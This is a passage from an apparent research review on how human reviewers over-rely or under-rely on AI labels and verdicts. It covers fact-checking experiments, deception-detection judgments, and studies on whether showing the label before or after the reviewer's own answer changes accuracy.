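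This method removes the machine label from individual decisions but not from rule writing. Participants who worked with the model saw its prediction beside each comment as they decided whether to trust it, so a wrong prediction could still have seemed right to them. The group without the model saw no predictions but wrote a different kind of rule, so comparing the groups does not isolate the label's influence. A mistake in a rule could also do more damage than a mistake about one comment, because the rule applies to every comment that contains the word.

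## Fact-checking experiments with model verdicts

A reviewer can check a factual claim, such as that Neptune has more than 13 moons, in a reference work, but no reference work settles whether a remark is toxic. A fact-checking model can therefore give a true-or-false verdict alone, a verdict with reasons, or only the evidence it found, so that the reviewer decides. Researchers can also say with more confidence which machine labels are wrong, which lets them measure over-reliance directly.

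### Explanations and retrieved passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these kinds of help in an experiment with 80 crowdworkers. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims were hard because other crowdworkers had written them from Wikipedia articles to fool readers.

The study had five groups of 16 people. The first saw only the claims. The second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and the third saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5 that included its verdict. The fourth saw two GPT-3.5 arguments side by side, one for each verdict, and the fifth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. GPT-3.5 had the same ten paragraphs, and its verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

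The table shows how often people judged correctly, split by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right. The last column combines the two figures using the accuracy identity.

| Shown with the claim | Verdict right | Verdict wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 58% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 74% |
| Verdict with explanation | 87% | 35% | 76% |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 56% | 69% |
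| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 77% |

Passages and explanations raised overall accuracy by about the same amount, but people took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, however, people who read its explanation were right on 35% of the claims, 14 points below people who had no help on the same claims. Those claims were harder even for people working alone, so comparing with unaided accuracy on all claims would have exaggerated the loss. Each figure in the "verdict wrong" column comes from only about 70 judgments, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

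Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that an explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted it. When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). In one such case, GPT-3.5 called a claim about the death and burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave details that confirmed it. Without the passages, people could check little except whether the explanation was consistent.

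Passages helped where GPT-3.5 was right and did no harm where it was wrong. However, the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of claims. When evidence was missing, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, and people who read the passages also did worse. Reading the passages therefore protects a reviewer when the model reasons badly about the evidence, but not when the search fails to find it.

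In the table, accuracy was 8 points higher with explanations than with passages when the model's verdict was right, and 19 points lower when it was wrong. If those differences held for other models, explanations would give higher accuracy than passages only if the model was right on more than about 70% of claims. GPT-3.5 was above that level, but a person who accepted all its verdicts would have scored 78%, slightly better than any of the five groups.

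### Ten ways of showing a model's work

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, report a much larger study from Google DeepMind. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was the gold standard.

The fact-checking model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for the task. It divided each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained how they related to each claim, and gave an overall verdict of accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict, so it could range from 50% to 100%.

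In the first wave of the study, 475 online workers judged the sentences without help from the model. They were right 75.1% of the time, and the model 87.7%. But the model was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Jain and colleagues ran the second wave to find out whether the model's output could still help people judge these sentences.

The second wave had ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different part of the model's output. Everyone who saw quotations could also see the full search results. The table gives the outcome on the 280 sentences, with percentages where Jain and colleagues report them. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from the group without help.

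| Shown with the sentence | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change |
| Quotations | better (79.3%) | no clear change (64.0%) |
| Quotations and reasoning, with or without confidence | better | no clear change |
| Verdict | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | better (86%) | worse |
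| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | better (84%) | worse |
| Arguments for both verdicts | no clear change | no clear change |

Quotations without a verdict were the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. The accuracy identity gives the same total, since 0.605 × 79.3 + 0.395 × 64.0 is 73.3. The baseline is 69.3% in a figure caption but 67.3% in the appendix. The appendix is almost certainly right, because the identity gives 0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5, or 67.4%. Quotations therefore raised accuracy by six points rather than the four implied by the caption.

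That gain had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with the baseline. If none of the nine displays had any effect, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be nearly one in five. The finding is more credible because Si and colleagues had already found, with a different model and different claims, that evidence alone helped where the model was right and did not hurt where it was wrong.

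People who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict together correctly judged 86% of the sentences that the model got right, the highest figure for any display. Their overall accuracy was 69.8%, which implies that they correctly judged only about 45% of the sentences that the model got wrong, compared with 61.5% for people without help. These losses cancelled most of the gains on the other sentences, even though the display included several warnings that the model's output could be misleading.

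Si and colleagues' figures predict this result well. By those figures, when the model is right 60.5% of the time, people would judge 69% of claims correctly with passages and 66% with a verdict and explanation. The two kinds of help worked equally well in the earlier experiment but not here, mainly because Jain and colleagues tested them where the model was least accurate.

### Whether a bare verdict is safer

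Where the model was wrong, showing its verdict with a confidence figure significantly lowered accuracy, while showing the verdict alone did not. The estimates don't differ sharply enough to conclude that the confidence figure caused the harm. On these sentences, a verdict with confidence lowered the odds of a right answer by about 30% compared with no help. For the three displays in the table that had a verdict or reasoning but no significant loss, the estimated reductions ranged from 16% to 29%, and the smallest p-value was just above the usual limit of 0.05. A verdict alone probably did some harm too, on the order of four to eight percentage points, but the experiment was too small to confirm this.

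Showing the model's reasoning made a clearer difference. When the model was wrong, seeing its verdict with quotations and reasoning lowered people's odds of a right answer by about 54%, or by 47% if they also saw its confidence. A reviewer who disagrees with a bare "inaccurate" can only weigh it against her own view, but if the model also gives an argument with citations, she has to find the flaw in it.

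The model's low confidence should have made participants cautious about its verdicts. Its confidence was between 50% and 62% on all 280 sentences, which the display described as low, and 50% is no better than a coin toss. Jain and colleagues told participants to treat the percentage as the chance that the model's verdict was right. Participants who saw the full output with these figures still did significantly worse than the unaided group on the sentences the model got wrong.

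Paying for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance either. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus, equal to an hour's pay, for people who got at least 80% of their verdicts right. On the sentences that the model misjudged, unaided people were right 67.1% of the time with the bonus and 61.4% without it. People who saw the model's verdict and reasoning still did significantly worse than the unaided group with the same bonus. The bonus seems to have made people work harder on difficult sentences when they worked alone, but not when they saw the model's reasoning.

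Quotations may be safer because a model can select good evidence but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a reviewer who sees only the evidence may still draw the right one. The selection matters, since the full search results alone did not help, even though people who saw only those spent the longest on each sentence. A model could also influence reviewers without stating a verdict by selecting only quotations that support it. Jain and colleagues did not test deliberately one-sided selections.

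### Arguments for both verdicts

Showing an argument for each verdict is another way to avoid steering the reviewer. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, when GPT-3.5's own verdict was wrong, people who saw both arguments were 56% accurate, compared with 35% for people who saw only the argument for that verdict. But when GPT-3.5 was right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, because people also saw an argument for the wrong answer.

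Some of those arguments were good enough to mislead. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history, with 2,326 wins. GPT-3.5 argued for the claim by repeating that he ranks third and against it by saying he ranks fifth, citing Wikipedia both times. He ranks fifth, but a reader could not tell this from the two arguments. The most common reason participants gave for their choices was that one side seemed more convincing (42% of the reasons given).

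In another 27% of cases, participants noticed that both arguments supported the same answer. GPT-3.5 sometimes defended the wrong verdict so poorly that its argument supported the right one. For the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons, the opposing argument cited Neptune's 14 moons as a contradiction. Such failures helped participants, and a model better at arguing for falsehoods would produce fewer of them.

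Jain and colleagues got a weaker result with the same idea. Their participants saw two complete analyses with opposite verdicts and judged 64.9% of the 280 sentences correctly, the lowest accuracy of any group. Their accuracy was not significantly different from that of people who had no help, whether the model's usual verdict was right or wrong. The two analyses together were about twice as long as the next longest display, and the researchers suspect that many people ignored them. The researchers also had not trained the model to generate arguments for a verdict it would not normally give.

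### Sending people only the doubtful sentences

Jain and colleagues obtained a separate gain by dividing the sentences between the model and people. They accepted the model's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used people's verdicts for the other 280 sentences. On these, the majority vote of people working without help was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model. (The 71.3% in the table above is a different result.) This added about 30 correct sentences and raised accuracy over all 1,918 from 87.7% to 89.3%.

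This gain comes from using the model's confidence to decide which sentences go to people, who judge them independently, without seeing a machine label. It works because people and the model have partly different weaknesses. On the sentences above the confidence cut-off, the model was right about 92% of the time, and people would mostly have introduced errors.

The researchers chose the cut-off after seeing which values worked best on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones. The method also needs a model whose confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong.

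In a further run, 264 people judged the doubtful sentences with the help of quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of these sentences, which brought the accuracy of the whole procedure to 91.3%, up from 89.3%. Jain and colleagues credit the quotations for the rise, but the run had no unaided group and was open to people who had practised in earlier runs. In a third wave, practised raters without any help brought overall accuracy to 90.3%, so the quotations may account for only part of the rise.

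### Evidence beside a verdict

Many chatbots now link to sources with their answers, so a reviewer can check the evidence, but only after seeing the verdict. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people given both passages and an explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people given passages alone, so they evidently read the passages. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, they judged 43% of claims correctly. That was better than with the explanation alone (35%) and worse than with the passages alone (54%), but there were too few judgments to be confident in either difference.

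Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied this arrangement with 208 online participants and eight claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw a verdict from the language model Qwen2.5-14B, with its certainty as a percentage, and could open two short pieces of evidence with one click. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's level of certainty, and a third saw no explanation. The researchers chose the claims so that the model was wrong on half of them.

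Participants opened the evidence far more often than people usually click a chatbot's links. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked links 10% to 28% of the time. In this one, 64% of participants opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, and only three never opened any. The share who opened everything was highest in the group without an explanation (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups), which suggests that some people treated the explanation as a substitute for the evidence.

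Participants accepted the model's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong, so they could often tell the difference. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed these rates. Warren and colleagues infer that explanations need not cause over-reliance when the evidence is readily available.

Every group had both the evidence and a verdict, so the experiment cannot show that the evidence protected people, and it has no unassisted baseline for calculating over-reliance. People also faced an unusual choice, either to use the model's prediction or to "do more research", so they could reject a wrong verdict without knowing the right one.

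The researchers adopted that choice after a pilot in which they asked people whether each claim was true. Participants concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the model, so the researchers changed the question and set a five-minute limit for each claim to direct attention to the model's output. The pilot had only a few participants, but it suggests that the question affects how much weight people give a verdict. Reviewers may look for evidence when asked whether a claim is true, but start from the model's answer when asked to approve or reject it.

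The certainty figures were also hard to interpret. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model judged this claim false, and the screen gave its certainty as 31%. The researchers had calculated this figure from how the model spread its probability over three possible verdicts, but a participant might reasonably have read it as a 69% chance that the claim was true.

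### Belief in true and false headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) studied ordinary readers who come across a machine's fact check below a news story, whereas Si, Jain and Warren and their colleagues asked people to check claims. The 2,159 participants, chosen to resemble the US population, saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it.

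GPT-3.5 produced the fact checks in early 2023, without web access. It labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, but only three of the 20 true headlines as true. It labeled four of the true headlines as false and gave no definite verdict on the other 13, some of which reported events too recent to be in its training data.

The table compares people who always saw the fact checks with people who saw none.

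| Headline | GPT-3.5's answer | Number of headlines | Change in share of people who believed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | not significant |
| True | False | 4 | down 12.8 points |
| False | False | 18 | not significant |
| False | Unsure | 2 | up 9.1 points |

Both significant changes in belief were for the worse. Discernment, the usual summary measure, is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe. It fell by 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The six headlines behind the two harmful changes account for about 3.5 of those points. The fact checks misled people about a few stories, but an average over all 40 headlines would have suggested that the checks had very little effect.

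The increase for the two uncertain answers may have occurred because readers had just seen GPT-3.5 reject most of the false headlines outright. Although "I don't know" alone gives no reason to believe a headline, readers could reasonably have taken GPT-3.5's failure to reject one as a mild endorsement. That reasoning would be sound for this set, because 13 of the 15 headlines that GPT-3.5 was unsure about were true, but it still misled readers about the other two.

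The 18 correct "false" verdicts had no significant effect on belief. DeVerna and colleagues also tested correct fact checks written by people. These left belief in false headlines largely unchanged too, but raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points and discernment by 18. So on this set, readers mostly needed help recognising true stories, and GPT-3.5 was much worse at that than at rejecting false ones.

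The human fact checks do not offer a fair comparison of people with machines. They were right about every headline, stated a clear verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation. The researchers also collected responses to them in 2024, a year after the others, when some of the stories may have been more familiar. The comparison does show that readers will act on a fact check if it is clear and correct.

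Another group could choose whether to see GPT-3.5's answer for each headline. Discernment in this group was almost the same as with no fact checks. When an answer correctly labeled a headline false, people who opened it were more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. The answers are unlikely to have caused this. People probably opened them for stories they already found believable, then kept their opinion.

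Verdicts on true claims matter in practice because users ask about true claims too. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts that users had asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to fact-check. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. It gave a mixed verdict on 20% of all the posts it answered. An experiment that tests only false claims would miss both the benefit of confirming true ones and the harm of wrongly casting doubt on them.

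### Overruling a better judge

People can also give a machine's verdict too little weight. In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) asked people to describe an important plan for the coming week, such as attending a brother's wedding. Some described a real plan of their own, and others pretended that someone else's plan was theirs. A program learned to tell the two apart by counting types of words, and it correctly classified 69% of the descriptions it had not seen before.

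Then 586 other people judged 325 of these descriptions by moving a slider from "certainly truthful" to "certainly deceptive". The slider started in the middle for one group and at the program's score for two others. One of these two groups could move it anywhere, and the other only 10 points either way. Participants earned extra money for each correct judgment. The researchers averaged about three people's answers for each description.

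| Who judged | Overall accuracy | Lies identified | Truthful descriptions identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to change the score | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

People who could freely change the program's score did no better than people who never saw it. They were wrong on 53% of the descriptions that the program had classified correctly, a severe case of under-reliance. Their verdicts matched the program's on 46.8% of descriptions, compared with 47.1% for people who never saw its score.

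This result is surprising for a theory of anchoring, because starting the slider at the program's score should have been an ideal anchor. The division into two categories did not hide a smaller pull either. If the final positions had stayed even slightly closer to the program's scores, lies would have tended to end up nearer the deceptive end than truthful descriptions. A lie ended up nearer that end than a truthful description only 49% of the time, about what chance would produce. It is hard to explain why the program's accuracy was lost completely, since anyone who left some of the sliders alone would have preserved part of it.

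Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute the errors to truth bias, the tendency to assume that other people are honest. Participants moved most scores towards "truthful", and moved the scores of lies further than those of truthful descriptions. Based on a later experiment, some of the same researchers think that people are cautious about accusing someone of lying because a false accusation has harmful social consequences, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. The task in that experiment was hypothetical and accuracy earned no reward, so it may not show how people behave when missing a lie also does harm.

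If this explanation is right, the verdict a machine label gives matters as well as its accuracy. A reviewer may readily accept a label of "honest" but resist a label of "deceptive". People do not always resist, though. Kleinberg and Verschuere describe an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews in which people who saw a classifier's label were right 95.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best classifier alone. Fake hotel reviews are easier to recognise than false plans, so those participants may have had less reason to disagree with the label.

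Limiting changes to 10 points protected accuracy mainly because it left people little room to alter the program's scores. People still did not improve on the program, even on the 180 descriptions that it scored between 40% and 60%, where its scores were least decisive. The program was right on 62% of these, people with limited control on 59%, and people with full control on 55%.

In the DeepMind study, by contrast, participants could search the web, and they did better than the model on sentences where its verdict was uncertain. Judges in Kleinberg and Verschuere's study usually had no way to know whether a stranger really had a brother or a wedding to attend. The researchers had hoped they would notice implausible details, such as a plan to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which is not on the network. Sending a machine's uncertain cases to people is useful only if they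 have, or can obtain, information that the machine lacks.

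## Experiments on whether the label comes before or after the reviewer's own answer

An organisation that uses machine labels can show them before the text, beside it, after the reviewer has recorded an answer, or only when the reviewer asks. If reviewers repeat a model's mistakes because they start from its label or skip their own checking, they should repeat fewer when they have to judge the text before they see the label.

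Most of the experiments described so far compared showing a label with showing none, so they cannot test this prediction. A smaller group of experiments varied when reviewers saw the label. Some used texts, such as witness statements and news headlines. Others used photographs or tables of data, and their results may not carry over to text.

### Wrong advice about witness statements

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants from written testimony. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements that all pointed to the same verdict. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. The rating matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third.

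Everyone read the statements before seeing the AI's rating. The judgment-first group then rated the defendant's guilt as high, medium or low, saw the AI's rating, and either confirmed or modified it. The label-first group saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it first, then gave their own judgment after it had left the screen. The table shows how many people were right in the third case, where the AI was wrong.

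| Step | Judgment-first group | Label-first group |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, with the AI's rating off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The top row compares people who had not yet seen the wrong rating with people who had, so the 29-point difference shows the harm done by the label, not the benefit of a particular order. The bottom row tests timing, because both groups had seen the rating by then, and the nine-point difference there was not statistically significant. People who judged first gave better first answers, but at least 17 of the 49 who were right at first changed their answer after seeing the rating.

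Only 10 of 74 people in the judgment-first group and 15 of 76 in the label-first group adopted the wrong rating outright. By subtraction, another 32 and 35 people, respectively, must have chosen "medium", which the researchers counted as wrong. Someone who gives some credit to both the witnesses and the AI could reasonably choose "medium". A moderator who has to choose between "threat" and "not a threat" has no middle option, and the experiment doesn't show which she would choose.

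A second experiment tested 260 Spanish speakers on nine cases, three of which had a wrong rating. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on a scale from 0 to 100, while people who had seen it said 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the two groups said 80 and 71, respectively. But when people then confirmed or modified the wrong ratings, the order again made no detectable difference. Of the people who judged first, 31.3% were right in all three cases, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the rating first.

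### Answering, waiting or asking before seeing advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) report a more favourable result for delayed advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 American crowdworkers photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, and 75% of its suggestions identified the right ingredient.

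Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with or without a statement of its confidence when it was unsure. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The researchers call these three obstacles cognitive forcing functions. In another condition, participants had no AI help. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient. The last row is calculated from the other two using the accuracy identity and the AI's error rate, which was a quarter of the questions.

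| Questions | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion after an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When people saw a wrong suggestion immediately, they scored 41 points lower than with no AI. The obstacles reduced that drop to 22 points, so about half of the over-reliance remained. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with an obstacle apparently used good suggestions slightly less. If those differences held for other models, immediate suggestions would lead to higher accuracy than obstacles when the AI was right more than about 79% of the time.

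The 27% figure pools all three obstacles, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them. Their experiment supports putting an obstacle before the label, but it doesn't show that the obstacle has to be a recorded answer. Showing the label only on request worked in this experiment, but in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment with headlines, people who could choose whether to open GPT-3.5's fact checks were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who had no fact checks.

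Participants also rated the systems with obstacles as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). Average trust and willingness to use them were slightly lower, but not significantly so, and people found the task no more difficult. The designs that people trusted and preferred least tended to be the ones with which they did best when the suggestions were wrong. The researchers did not report how long people took under each design, but a 30-second wait is long given that participants averaged about 35 seconds per question across the whole study (15 minutes for 26 questions).

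### When answering first made matters worse

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, got the opposite result with tables of student records. They asked 300 online participants to imagine working in a university support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 students (73%), slightly above the 70% people achieved in a trial run. Participants either saw its prediction immediately or answered first and could then revise. Half of each group also saw which facts about the student best supported the prediction.

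People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction accepted more of its wrong predictions than people who saw the prediction first. The order had no direct effect on how much people said they trusted the AI. Explanations increased trust only among people who had answered first, so a finding about explanations under one order may not hold under the other.

Everyone saw the same 15 students, and only four were shown with a wrong prediction, so one or two unusually persuasive errors could have influenced the result. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that recording their own answer first reliably protects people from bad advice.

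### Acceptance and revision

Researchers usually measure reliance in label-first experiments by the agreement rate, the share of all final answers that match the machine's. When reviewers answer before seeing the label, researchers usually use the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the reviewer changes her answer to the machine's. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) explains that the switch rate can be calculated only if the reviewer's first answer is known.

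The same behaviour can produce very different agreement and switch rates. Take the invented reviewers who are right on 80% of texts alone, and a model that is right on 90%. If their errors are independent, the reviewers' first answers match the label on 740 of 1,000 texts and differ from it on 260. If they then switch on half of those 260, their final answers match the label on 870 texts. The agreement rate is 87% and the switch rate is 50%. A label-first experiment would measure only the 87%, though the reviewers would have agreed with the label on 74% of texts without seeing it.

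Acceptance of wrong labels is ambiguous in the same way. On the 100 texts that the model gets wrong, 20 of the reviewers' first answers already contain the same mistake. If reviewers switch to the wrong label on half of the other 80, the total rises to 60. In a label-first experiment, reviewers would appear to accept 60% of wrong labels, although the label caused only 40 of those 60 errors. Random assignment to the two orders addresses this problem in the comparison by Spillner and colleagues, since mistakes that happen to match the label should be equally common in both groups. The problem remains when someone compares an agreement rate from one study with a switch rate from another.

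People may also revise some answers because they look at the item a second time. Neither Agudo and colleagues nor Spillner and colleagues had a group that answered twice without seeing an AI's view, so they cannot separate this effect from that of the advice.

### Whether people cling to their first answer

A recorded answer could itself become an anchor. A reviewer who has committed to "not a threat" may defend that choice against a label she would have accepted before answering. The procedure would then reduce the influence of correct labels as well as wrong ones.

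Some evidence suggests that people give a machine's answer less weight if they have already given their own. Spillner and colleagues describe an experiment in which veterinary radiologists were less likely to agree with an AI if they had first recorded their own reading. Agudo and colleagues describe one in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and its 68% accuracy rate, and changed their answer in only a minority of cases. The online workers in ChatBench, who answered before seeing a language model's reply, also gave it too little weight. Only the experiment with radiologists compared the two orders. In the other two, people might have discounted the advice just as much if they had seen it first.

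Less agreement with the label is also not necessarily worse, because some of the labels people reject are wrong. Agudo and colleagues summarise an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people estimated the chance that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People who made their own estimate first and revised it after seeing the algorithm's were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's estimate first and those who never saw it.

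In the witness-statement experiment, at least a third of the people who had judged the case correctly gave up their answer when they saw the AI's wrong rating, though the rest may have defended theirs. The task may have encouraged people to switch, because the second step asked them to confirm or modify the AI's rating, not their own. Reviewers might resist both bad and good labels more if the screen showed their own answer and asked whether they wanted to change it, but none of these experiments tested that difference in wording.

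The objection is strongest for an accurate model. By the calculation from the meal experiment, obstacles lowered accuracy by about five points where the AI was right and raised it by 19 where it was wrong. With a model that is right 95% of the time, people have 19 chances to reject good advice for every chance to catch a mistake. Judging first is then likely to reduce the number of right answers, though it may still be worthwhile if the reviewer's job is to find the errors.

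### True and false tags on headlines

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, measured what people believed a week after seeing a label. In two experiments with 2,683 participants in total, people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some beside it, and some just after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

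| When the tag appeared | Change in misclassified headlines a week later, compared with no tags |
|---|---|
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |
| Beside the headline | 8.6% fewer |
| After the reader's rating | 25.3% fewer |

The advantage of showing tags after the rating came mainly from true headlines. For false ones, tags beside the headline and tags after the rating reduced belief by similar amounts. The tags were always right and none came from a model, so the experiment shows how timing affects memory of correct information but doesn't test whether people catch a machine's errors.

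The researchers think a late tag works as feedback. Readers who have just called a story false are surprised to learn that it is true, and people remember surprising corrections better. If readers see "false" in advance, they may barely take in the headline and so have little to connect the correction to.

This effect differs from the one that matters to a moderator at work. A moderator decides while the label is in front of her or fresh in her mind, so she doesn't need to remember it for long. A week later, a reader has only her memory of the headline and perhaps of the tag. A label can therefore have a large effect on the immediate answer and almost none on later belief.

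In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) showed 418 participants 12 true headlines and three invented ones. Depending on their group, participants were warned about each invented headline before seeing it, while seeing it, or after rating it. At first, people warned in advance rated the invented political headlines 0.7 to 1.3 points lower on a five-point scale than people warned after rating. Two weeks later, when everyone saw the headlines again without warnings, the difference between these two groups was about 0.1 points and no longer significant.

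Grady and colleagues found that the early warning still worked slightly better after two weeks than the one beside the headline, whereas Brashier and colleagues found early tags the least useful. The early tag in the Brashier study was a word on a separate screen, while the early warning in the Grady study covered the headline until the reader clicked to acknowledge it, which may have made it harder to forget. The Grady study also tagged no true headlines, and the late tag's clearest advantage in the Brashier study was on true headlines.

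What reviewers believe later matters when they are learning a policy or will see the same claim again without a label. In those cases, recording an answer before seeing the label could help them learn from it. The same surprise might also make them remember a wrong label, but neither study tested wrong labels.

### Summaries before or after reviews

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied AI summaries of customer reviews, which shopping sites often place above the reviews. They showed 278 Americans the descriptions of four products, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product, participants then saw an AI summary followed by four reviews, or the reviews followed by the summary, and rated the product after each step. The researchers had edited Amazon's summaries to make positive and negative versions, so the summary and the reviews sometimes conflicted.

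The summary moved people's attitude to the product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after them. The regression results imply that nearly all of this difference came from negative summaries, which moved attitudes by about 1.5 points when they came first and 0.6 when they came second. Positive summaries moved attitudes by about 0.3 points when they came first and 0.2 when they came second. The sellers' descriptions had probably already made people like the products, so positive summaries had little room to improve attitudes further. The reviews moved attitudes by about the same amount in either position, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

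Wang and colleagues interpret the order effect as anchoring, but rational updating could also produce it. A summary read after the reviews often repeats what the reader has just learned, while reviews read after a summary still add detail. This explanation is weaker when the two conflict, because a summary of all the reviews should count for more than any four of them, yet in those cases people moved further towards the reviews.

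Participants also often misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful although the summary had moved their rating more. The reverse happened in about 5%. Asking reviewers whether a label affected them is therefore less reliable than recording their answers before and after they see it. The study measured attitudes and willingness to buy, which have no right answer, so it cannot show whether either order led to better judgments.

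### Repeated exposure to labels

Labels may affect a reviewer differently at first than after she has seen many of them. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, distinguish several effects that a simple comparison combines. Suppose a moderator who has never seen labels is right on 80% of messages. Her accuracy rises to 86% when labels first appear, then settles at 83% as she gets used to them and checks less. If the labels are then removed, her accuracy falls to 76% because she is out of practice.

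The immediate effect of the labels is a gain of six points, and the habituation effect is a loss of three. The global effect is their sum, a gain of three points over never having labels. The skilling effect is the change in her unaided work after using labels, here a loss of four points.

Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin for each message to decide whether the moderator sees a label. Each moderator then serves as her own comparison, but her unlabelled messages no longer show how she would work if she had never seen labels. If seeing labels on half of the messages is enough to change her habits fully, the experiment will compare 83% with 76% and show a gain of seven points, when the true gain is three. Other habits would bias the result differently, for example if she learned to ignore labels after a series of false alarms.

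Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They recommend trials in which some people always receive assistance, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. Researchers can then measure the immediate effect in people who start late and what happens to unaided skill in people who stop.

Exposure to AI can also affect the first answers in judgment-first experiments. From the second case onwards, participants in the study by Agudo and colleagues gave their "unaided" first answers after seeing the AI rate earlier cases. Buçinca and colleagues gave each participant two designs in turn, so habits from one could carry over to the other. People who know advice is coming may also put less effort into their first answers. First answers are a convenient baseline, but checking whether they match unassisted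 work requires a separate group that never sees labels.

### Keeping the first answer

Organisations can use a reviewer's first answer without asking the same reviewer to reconsider it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should judge first, the AI should give a second opinion, and a separate person or committee should examine disagreements. This preserves a reviewer's good first answer even if she would have changed it after seeing a wrong label.

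*WhoSaidIt*, the multilingual project described earlier, followed a similar procedure to avoid anchoring. One trained annotator per language labelled the texts without seeing the model's answers. A senior expert then examined a random selection of the labels and some of the cases where the annotator and the model disagreed. If a case remained ambiguous, the annotator's original label stood. The project did not compare this order with any other, so it provides no evidence that the method works.

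The procedure reduces the model's influence without eliminating it. The expert who settles a disagreement can see the model's answer, so it may anchor her judgment even though it did not anchor the annotator's. If the annotator and the model make the same error, they don't disagree, and only the random checks can catch it. The model also influenced the annotators' guidelines before annotation began. The project's experts had used GPT-4o to find patterns in earlier labels and had written the guidelines partly from its suggestions.

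## Experiments on stated confidence and stated accuracy

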